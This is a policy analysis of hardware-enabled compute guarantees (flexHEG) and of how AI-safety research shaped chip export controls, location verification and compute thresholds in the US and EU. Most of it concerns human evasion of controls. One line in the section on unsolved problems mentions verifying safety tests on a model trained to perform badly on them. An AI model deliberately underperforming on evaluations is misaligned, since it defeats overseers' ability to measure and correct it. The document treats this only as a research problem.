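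Phones normally accept new system software only if the manufacturer has signed it cryptographically. A flexHEG could require signatures from several parties, such as four out of five governments, before accepting an update, so that no single party could change the rules. To make owners install updates, the device could stop the chip unless it received a new license every three months or so, and each license would specify the oldest software version still allowed.

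That last feature matters only if the device enforces rules. If the device only did verification, its owner could run anything and choose whether to send proof to someone else. Updates could be voluntary, because each certificate would record which version of the checks the device had used.

### Proving that a training run stayed below a limit

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the level above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training. Petrie and Aarne give a procedure for counting the operations across many chips:

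1. The developer turns every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. While a chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations, using the chip's performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log listing every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each had done.
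4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.
5. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the counts behind the finished weights and signs a certificate that the total is below 10²⁴.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Say chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. With only a running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, the log shows that B's total already includes A's 2,000, so the correct total is 3,000. The log takes up about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

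The certificate does not reveal the exact total or anything about the model's design or training data. The count would also resolve part of the dispute over what to include in training compute, because it automatically covers compute used to generate synthetic data on the same system. However, it can miss compute used on outputs the developer discards, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning.

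A developer could try to cheat by doing most of the training elsewhere and loading the half-trained model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering." To prevent it, the device could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had inspected the data or it was several months old. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in a series of separate runs would take at least 30 months. A developer willing to wait that long could still cheat. The delay would also be awkward for honest developers whose models learn from live websites or recent conversations with users, unless an auditor could approve that data quickly.

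A certificate for one model doesn't rule out that the developer secretly trained a larger one. To rule that out, the developer would have to account for all the work its chips had done and show that it added up to the full capacity of its data centers. Even then, the accounting would cover only the chips that the verifier knew about.

### Cost, time and ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research group could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. They break the work into parts:

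| Part | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of whether existing network cards could serve as guarantee processors | 2–4 |
| Open design for a new guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| A precise way to describe and check each step of a workload | About 20 |
| Tools to translate ordinary AI programs into that form | About 4 |
| Automated checks of basic rules, such as compute limits | 4 |
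| Automated checks of more complicated rules | 10 or more |

These figures add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and installing them in data centers. The top of the cost range is only about the price of 3,300 H100s. AI systems have become much better at programming since April 2025, so the estimates for software may now be too high. AI probably speeds up testing the enclosure less, because people have to physically try to break it.

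The same team describes four ways to add the functions to AI chips. The faster options have weaker security.

| Option | What it would involve | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Using security features in current chips to sign records of a workload | Can verify use but not prevent it; weak against skilled attackers with physical access |
| Firmware | Reprogramming small processors already inside the chip | Needs the manufacturer's help and stays open to some physical attacks |
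| Retrofit | Adding a device to existing servers or replacing their network cards | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
| Built in | Adding a guarantee processor to new chips | Needs the manufacturer's help and takes longest |

The network card is the most promising place for an outside group to start. It handles the traffic between servers, and a data center can replace it without a redesign of the AI chip, as Amazon has done with its own cards. If either a new network card or a firmware update proved straightforward, Petrie and Aarne thought it could be deployed in two to four years. For a version built into the chip, they estimated that the chipmaker would need one to four years to add it to its designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before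 companies finished the data centers planned for the rest of the decade. On most of their estimates, a built-in version would miss that date.

The computing overhead looks manageable. Encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to neighboring chips would use about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting traffic to the wider network would use about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne guess that data centers would normally tolerate an overhead of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it.

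Checking rules more complicated than a compute limit remains an unsolved problem. A full record of what 100,000 chips did would grow by about a gigabyte a second, too much for each device to store and examine alone. The devices would have to divide the checks across the cluster in a way that is still impossible to fool. It is also unclear how a device could reliably recognize reinforcement learning, or confirm that a safety test accurately measured a model trained to do badly on it.

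Other questions can't be answered from the computation at all. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system searching software for security flaws. The guarantee processor would detect the same calculations whether the user wanted to repair the flaws or use them in an attack. FlexHEG is therefore much better suited to enforcing limits on training than to preventing misuse of a finished model.

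### Use in international agreements

The main reason to build flexHEG is that rival states may want to restrain AI development but refuse to let each other's inspectors see their models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of agreement. In one, states use the devices to prove that they are keeping agreed limits, and the others retaliate if the proof stops. In the other, the chips themselves enforce the limits, and the states must agree on any change to the rules.

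Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than an enforced one, partly because a state under an enforced agreement might secretly find a way to free its own chips and then refuse to sign the update that would close the gap or release everyone else's. No state could abandon an enforced agreement overnight, but with verification, the other side could respond immediately if one stopped complying.

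They also model when two rival blocs would have reason to keep an agreement. The agreement could hold if both sides saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, valued winning the race at around 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and had no more than a 75% chance of winning if they broke the agreement first.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe both 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If catastrophe is worse than defeat, keeping the agreement is the better choice. But for a leader who values victory at 3, breaking it is worth about 2.03, and catastrophe would have to count as roughly −10 to change that leader's mind. Good verification reduces the head start a cheater can gain, but it can't do much about a leader who badly wants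 to win.

States would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending one finished device in every 1,000 for detailed testing. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of picking at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 10,000 compromised devices, enough for a serious training cluster, it would be over 99.99%. The tests would still have to recognize the fault. A state that wanted to steal a model would be harder to catch, because it might need to compromise only one device.

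### Control, tampering and older chips

The most serious political objection is that whoever controls the updates could control much of the world's AI computing. A government could demand more information than it needed or shut down its opponents' chips. Petrie and colleagues reply that several major states would have to approve each rule, and that devices used only for verification would not let governments block any computing. Devices that also enforce rules could always permit a basic level of use, such as work on small clusters.

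Requiring several signatures protects states from one another better than it protects citizens, because governments that disagree about most things might still agree on a rule that served them all. The original concept included permanent limits on future updates, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could have them. They also argue that if AI became as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments would impose some form of oversight anyway, and flexHEG would at least make it more private. That is a better argument for a verification device than for a built-in power to disable chips, which a government could keep using after the danger had passed or proved smaller than it feared.

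States are also the attackers most likely to defeat the device. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products had the top rating under the main US standard for protecting encryption hardware, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Longview considers the device more promising against states that want to cheat secretly, since they would have to open many devices without leaving a trace. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so even a modest risk of discovery per chip would add up to a large risk for the whole run.

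Chips already sold would have no flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, retrofits. Most of these chips belong to a few large companies, which makes a census realistic. Gaming chips could probably stay exempt, because a state or a large company would struggle to collect enough of them unnoticed.

Unmodified chips would also matter less over time. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, chips sold before flexHEG became standard would make up only about 8% of the total three years later. But those chips would still be as powerful as before, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models than they can today. Aarne and Petrie answer that the leading developers will have even better models and can use them to defend against weaker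 ones. That might work for cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring if the danger is losing control of a model, where a single failure could be enough.

Chipmakers could refuse to support flexHEGs. They have to sign any firmware update, and a replacement network card would still need the cooperation of data-center operators. Nvidia has called kill switches a bad idea, and a flexHEG that enforces rules could work as one. Petrie and colleagues suggest creating demand through government purchasing, security standards for data centers and export rules that favor protected chips. These measures would give chipmakers a commercial reason to add tamper protection and signed records of use, but much less reason to let foreign governments vote on what a chip may do. Companies also want tamper protection and signed records to guard their own model weights.

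### What exists in December 2026

Most of the identified funding for flexHEG has come from private donors. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for prototypes within 12 months and required most grantees' work to be open source. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the $4.1 million in grants the fund then recommended. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million of this, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recommendations were $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil and $1.23 million for Amodo Design. TamperSec was to receive $461,000, and university groups in California, Oregon and Massachusetts about $1 million between them.

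Longview's 2025 call offered another $2 million to $10 million, but for a wider range of work that included location checks and limits on how fast data can leave a server. Longview was also considering a dedicated organization to build flexHEGs within two to three years. Even if both funders spent everything they planned and Longview's full amount went to flexHEG, the total would be about $14 million, near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range. ARIA paid for the three reports. A call under its *Safeguarded AI* program covered AI-assisted mathematical checking of cyber-defense software. That work could help verify a guarantee processor's code, but the call wouldn't fund the device.

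The 2024 memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was a coordinated effort. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned one prototype, which measured a chip's power use in detail, but they gave no test results. They listed the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the automated checks as future work. The three reports describe a plausible design but do not show that a complete device works on a leading AI chip. A successful test of one part would help, but governments would also need to see skilled attackers fail to defeat the whole system.

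Neither the American export rules in force nor the Chip Security Act requires a guarantee processor. Nvidia's rollout of Fleet Intelligence doesn't commit the company to flexHEG, and no other chipmaker or government appears to have committed to the full design. FlexHEG is still only a published design, although BIS's 2023 consultation raised a simpler version of the idea. The licensing bill that Representative Foster plans for 2027 would revive part of the idea.

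### Why location checks got further

Some of the same people, including Aarne, started work on both location verification and flexHEG. The two ideas fared differently more because of what governments wanted at the time than because of who was involved.

Export controls already banned sending certain chips to China, so officials had an immediate use for evidence of where chips were. Compute thresholds don't limit the size of models that developers may train, and governments generally accept developers' own figures for the compute they use. FlexHEG could provide better figures, but regulators have shown little sign of wanting them enough to require new hardware.

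The AI Diffusion Rule might have changed that. Petrie and colleagues expected its security requirements for foreign data centers to create early demand for tamper protection and signed records of use, so that companies would improve the technology before anyone needed it for a treaty. A month after the report's date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. This removed the first step in the report's path to adoption, though companies still have their own reasons to protect valuable models.

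Location checks are also much easier to introduce. They can work on chips already in use, and Nvidia could build a version itself and impose it on customers without giving anyone else access to its designs. FlexHEG would require chipmakers, data-center operators and eventually rival governments to agree on new hardware. It also has to meet a higher standard, since a state that gives up a lead in AI because of a certificate needs to be confident the certificate is true.

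If governments agreed to limit training in the next year or two, they would probably have to begin without flexHEG. For that reason, Petrie and colleagues recommend keeping inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work available. Existing seals and cameras could also make tampering harder to hide. These methods would expose more of each country's AI work to its rivals, which is the problem flexHEG is meant to solve.

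## How far the outcomes can be traced to research

Researchers published designs for location checks in 2024, and by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put chip tracking into the annual defense bill. The research may have produced that law. It is also possible that Congress lost patience with smuggling and would have required some kind of tracking anyway. A claim that research mattered to a policy can mean any of three things:

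- The policy would not exist without the research.
- The policy would exist, but it would have come later.
- The policy would have come at the same time but with a different design, such as another threshold or another way to comply.

The claim that research led a government to act is the hardest to defend, because a government usually has several reasons to act and several groups urging it to. Claims that research shaped the design of a law are easier to check against the law's wording. Even then, a match with an earlier paper may only mean that two groups who knew the same facts reached the same answer.

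### Ways of testing a claim

Political scientists often explain single events by process tracing. They list the rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it. Some evidence is a "hoop," meaning that the claim fails without it. If a paper caused a provision, for example, officials must have known the paper's ideas before they settled on the provision. Other evidence is a "smoking gun," which would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as an email in which an official pastes a researcher's paragraph into a draft.

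Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the ideas reached officials in time | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Smoking gun: an email with the copied paragraph | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

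Failing the hoop test nearly rules out the claim, but passing it adds little support. Finding the email would nearly prove the claim, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, because officials seldom publish their email.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed for public programs, has the more modest aim of making a reasoned case that the work contributed to a result, usually with no estimate of how much. The evaluator writes down each step by which the work was supposed to produce the result, then looks for evidence of each step and of other causes. For a paper on chip tracking, the steps might be that congressional staff read it, used it to draft a bill, and kept its method through the negotiations.

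Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that the tools for evaluating services such as food banks are almost useless for advocacy, because an issue can go nowhere for decades and then move in weeks, opponents adapt, and many groups push at once. The US campaigns for health care reform and for limits on greenhouse gases had similar strategies and a great deal of money. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the limits on greenhouse gases never reached the Senate floor, and Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. They see evaluation as a craft that depends on judgment, and think funders should judge organizations over many years instead of individual campaigns.

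A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review responded to Teles and Schmitt's doubts with a framework of nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, to inform funders' judgment. The framework may help them choose what to fund, but it doesn't show who deserves credit afterward. The doubts apply most strongly to attempts to measure one organization's share of a success. Even without measuring that share, dates and wording can rule out some explanations of an outcome.

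### Cloud customer checks, date by date

Customer checks for cloud computing are a good case to test this way, because the main events are close together and well dated.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | President Trump orders identity checks on foreign cloud customers |
| By September 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI and RAND are arguing for customer checks aimed at AI |
| September 22, 2023 | The press reports that the White House is considering them |
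| October 20, 2023 | Egan and Heim post their paper |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Order 14110 |

The claim that Egan and Heim's paper led to the order's cloud provisions fails the hoop test, because Semafor reported the White House plan four weeks before the paper appeared. The identity checks are older still, and Lawfare describes the cloud rules as building on years of cybersecurity orders from both presidents. Egan and Heim also write that Microsoft and other AI researchers had already proposed the idea, which is credible because it weakens their own claim to originality.

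This doesn't rule out an earlier influence. Authors often brief officials or show them drafts months before posting a paper. Officials could also have read the earlier work on the same problem that Egan and Heim cite, which includes an article Heim co-wrote on how Chinese firms evade chip controls and a CSET study of access to compute through the cloud.

Trump's 2021 order had no compute threshold, while the plan that Semafor described in 2023 would have made cloud companies report customers who bought more than a certain amount of computing. RAND or other researchers may have suggested the threshold, but Microsoft or OpenAI, which had lobbyists and a commercial interest in the rule, are at least as likely a source. The newsletter Interconnected credited the two companies with pushing the idea and warned that it would benefit them, because large cloud providers can comply more easily than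 new competitors. Dated drafts or White House emails could show who suggested it.

The case that Egan and Heim's paper influenced the design is also weak. They wanted checks on both American and foreign customers above the threshold, but the government proposed reports only on foreign ones.

### Researchers in and around government

RAND's part in Order 14110 is better documented. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role. Its staff had supplied substantial written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, which contains the compute threshold and the cloud provisions, according to Politico. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the main points in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The letter says Matheny stated days before the signing that RAND had helped with the order. A RAND spokesperson described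 the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz had a reason to exaggerate RAND's part, since he opposed the order and tied it to what he called a censorship campaign, and RAND had a reason to play it down once the story was public. But even by RAND's own account, its staff recommended provisions to the people who wrote the order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week. Matheny had a reason to make his staff's work sound important, but he was not addressing funders or the press.

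Cruz also says that the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, gave a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. This is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because Alstott testified only three days before Semafor reported the cloud plan, and the White House had probably decided on some of these measures already. If RAND was helping with the drafts, it helped write both the testimony and the order, so comparing them can't show who persuaded whom. RAND has a good claim to have shaped the order's design, but there is little evidence that the White House would have issued no AI order without RAND.

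The October 2022 chip controls are the best case for research influencing policy through people who moved into government. Matheny founded CSET and then held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities, according to records obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. Saif Khan, who had co-written CSET's 2020 papers on chip controls, also joined the administration. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small White House team that acted on export controls before others understood why compute mattered.

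This supports the claim that officials who already believed compute drove AI progress had a reason to restrict chips in 2022, before ChatGPT had drawn most politicians' attention to AI. But the account comes from an interview with a member of that team. The administration may also have hired these people because it already wanted a harder line on Chinese technology, in which case their research had less effect on the policy than on their hiring.

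The Examiner, a conservative paper, emphasizes the money behind CSET, which received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which supports chip controls. The article's evidence of Anthropic's support is a letter from 2025, more than two years after the controls began. The article also says that the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports, but that was the Diffusion Rule, and the 2022 controls remained. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

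Donors have also paid for more junior staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (cited in Fortune, 2023). The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the main program and has placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Examiner. Horizon describes one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another as researching them at BIS. It says it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

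A fellow's presence in an office is worth investigating, but alone it proves little about the fellow's influence on policy. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, but his office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Negotiators then dropped the bill, so it had no legal effect, whatever the fellow contributed.

Donors outside AI safety also fund policy staff and think tanks. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. The left-wing magazine Jacobin reports in *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) that a donor with a stake in Nvidia sits on the board of a think tank that favors lighter AI regulation. These cases weaken the claim that safety donors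 are uniquely powerful, but they don't answer the objection that donors should not pay for government staff at all.

Public comments are little help in tracing influence on the chip rules, because BIS seldom names the commenter when it accepts a point.

### Where 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ came from

No official appears to have publicly explained who chose 10²⁶ FLOP for Order 14110. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, people who wrote such rules call the number an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing models from a more powerful next generation. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said the metric had emerged in "good faith" before the order but was already becoming obsolete.

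The order's threshold could plausibly have come from research. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that Egan and Heim cite, gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. The paper passes the hoop test because it came out more than three months before the order. It doesn't pass the smoking-gun test, because 10²⁶ is an easy number to reach independently. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an official who wanted a round number just above that would pick the next power of ten. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that AI companies as well as scholars had supported such a threshold, so the companies are also possible sources.

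The development of the EU's number is better documented. Tech Policy Press reports that stricter duties for the most powerful models looked likely after a negotiating session on October 24, 2023, six days before Biden signed his order. In early November, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators drafted criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. On November 28, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) suggested 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in the American order, and a separate test of 10,000 registered business users. By December 7, the number in the compromise text was 10²⁵, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

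The idea of a separate tier for powerful models therefore did not come from Biden's order, but the number in the November draft may well have. If so, any influence researchers had on the American number also reached Brussels indirectly. The reason for the tenfold cut nine days later isn't public, but one likely reason is that 10²⁶ would have covered no model then on the market, while 10²⁵ covered GPT-4.

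Outside experts gave negotiators conflicting advice. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a stricter tier for models with a significant impact on society (Stanford CRFM (2023)), as a compromise between the negotiators' positions, not its own ideal. The negotiators used compute for the automatic test and kept the number of business users as a factor in designating other models. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, approved of the duties but thought the compute threshold of 10²⁵ was too high, because to his knowledge it covered only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the agreement to guidance from the European Commission and proposals by Spain, which then chaired the Council.

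Heim and Koessler published their detailed case for thresholds in 2024, after both numbers were fixed, so their work could not have affected the original choice, though it could have helped later legislators defend the numbers. California, New York and South Korea also had the American order as a precedent, so they could have adopted 10²⁶ without reading any research.

### China, lobbying and elections

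Rivalry with China would probably have led to some chip controls even without compute research. BIS justified the 2022 rule mainly by citing China's military modernization, a concern that both American parties share. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, whose reporting duties reflected worries about dangerous models, but he kept the basic chip controls, which suggests that the concern about China was important. The comparison is imperfect, since he also dropped the Diffusion Rule, which was partly about China, and later let Nvidia sell H200s there.

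In Europe, industry pushed hard against rules for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence, found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. It argues that France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had the most effect, by persuading their governments to seek weaker duties. Yet the threshold became stricter in the last days of the negotiations, when this pressure was intense. Agence Europe reports that the codes of conduct those governments wanted survived as a way for developers to comply with the law, but not as a replacement for it.

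Microsoft and OpenAI favored customer checks, so it is harder to credit researchers with that idea than with one the industry opposed, such as location verification.

Elections have had larger effects than any paper in these cases. The change of president in January 2025 ended both Order 14110 and, in practice, the Diffusion Rule. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The new majorities do not take office until January, but members of the outgoing Congress could see which way voters were leaning while they negotiated the defense bill.

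### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Location verification advanced after two cases of alleged chip diversion. The Chip Security Act had gone ten months without a committee vote when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two others in March 2026 with diverting servers to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote a week later. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the indictment had given the effort "new urgency." Committees usually plan votes in advance, so the case may have made the vote easier without determining its date.

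The other case involved Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that grew out of a Chinese gaming company's offshore unit and became a major Nvidia customer. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it was helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips. Raj's *Explained* reports that Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. In October 2025, Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relayed the New York Times' allegations about the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

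Those allegations led to little visible action at first. Over the next two months, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act and Trump approved H200 sales to China. Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took over the investigation.

On October 29, 2026, the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China calls the spying allegation groundless. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on November 8 and resigned four days later. Events then moved quickly:

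- On November 16 Commerce issued the remote-access rule.
- On November 23 Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after President Trump lobbied for it, and Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List.
- On November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its tracking software.
- In early December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the defense bill.

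Lau and colleagues say that Huang's reinstatement added momentum to the effort to put chip bills in the defense bill. Comparing 2025 with 2026 supports them. The main allegation about the chips was public in October 2025 but led to no new restrictions. A year later, much the same allegation coincided with a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, and several new restrictions followed within six weeks. But the midterm elections came five days after the Times report, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of the elections.

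The scandal can't explain everything on the list. Commerce is unlikely to have produced a long and technical rule in 18 days, so officials had probably been working on remote access before October 29. The scandal may have settled a disagreement about whether to release the rule. The Treasury helped write it, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about Commerce's failure to blacklist Megaspeed. Nvidia had introduced its tracking software in December 2025, well before the Super Micro indictment or Huang's resignation. The scandal gave Nvidia a reason to make the software compulsory for neoclouds just before Huang was due to testify in Congress.

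### Having a design ready

These events explain the timing of location verification much better than its content. A smuggling case can prompt legislators to act, but they still need a technical method, such as timing a chip's reply to a server. The political scientist John Kingdon described how solutions can circulate for years until a problem and a favorable political moment open a "policy window." Teles and Schmitt found the same pattern in health care reform, where think tanks and advocacy groups had worked out the basic plan long before 2010, so presidential candidates had a workable plan to adopt when the opportunity came.

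Location verification fits this account well. CNAS and IAPS published their designs in 2024, before the bill and both of the 2026 cases. The July 2025 version of the bill included IAPS's method and its term "landmark." Networking research had already used the term, so the match isn't conclusive, but congressional staff are more likely to have got it from a Washington think tank's chip policy paper.

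This claim will be weaker if the Commerce Department lets every company comply through inventories, which governments used long before anyone wrote about AI chips. The research will then have contributed an option that nobody has to use. Nvidia's software may be a separate effect. Its engineers could have learned how to estimate location from delay through ordinary network practice, but the prospect of a mandate based on that method gave Nvidia a reason to offer its own version.

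On remote access to cloud computing, by contrast, the government mostly rejected the remedy that researchers proposed. Researchers showed in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, which may have helped to put the problem on the agenda. But the government eventually chose a license requirement much closer to the blanket ban that Egan and Heim had warned against, with customer checks as a secondary measure.

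People can use the policy-window account to excuse almost any failure. A flexHEG supporter can say that the design is ready but the right moment hasn't come, and nobody can prove otherwise. The claim would be easier to test if supporters said in advance what kind of event should lead governments to adopt the design, and how long they would wait before counting it as a failure. Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge a whole portfolio also helps, because it means weighing the cost of the designs nobody used against the value of the few that governments adopted.

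### Biases in the record

Organizations that depend on grants have a reason to advertise their successes. Teles and Schmitt observe that many groups will claim to have been decisive in any legislative victory. A typical impact report lists meetings, citations and comments submitted, which show activity but not effect. A report that named a clause, gave the date of the recommendation and quoted the earlier draft would be much better evidence of influence.

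Critics also overstate the influence of think tanks. Cruz and the Examiner wanted to show that donors had captured AI policy, which is more convincing if the think tanks were very powerful. RAND's chief executive and one of its fiercest critics both describe its influence as large, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if either had something to lose by saying so.

Private advice, however, is easy to underestimate. The Examiner published the records of Buchanan's hiring in April 2026, about five years after he joined the White House. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't apply to Congress and lets agencies withhold much of their internal discussion. A researcher who persuaded an official over lunch in 2021 to take chips seriously may have had more influence than any of the published papers, but there would be no way to tell, because conversations leave no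 documents.

Advice that governments ignored is easier to find, although hardly anyone collects it. The registry of chip owners that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 appeared only as a weaker reporting duty in the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. CSET advised BIS to delay the AI reporting requirement until allies had agreed to match it, but BIS instead left the proposal unfinished. A fair estimate of researchers' influence would count such cases too. It would still overstate the field's success if it relied only on these six cases, because they are unusually easy to trace into legal texts.

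Harm is the effect least likely to appear in an impact report. If the chip controls sped up Huawei's development, or the Diffusion Rule made allies less willing to cooperate on the next rule, the researchers who argued for those policies share some responsibility. The same uncertainty about causes also protects them from blame, and organizations that claim credit when BIS issues a control seldom revisit it if its effects are disappointing. Teles and Schmitt recommend asking years later whether a policy has lasted. A report written in January 2025 could have listed the Diffusion Rule as a success, but the rule was gone by that May.
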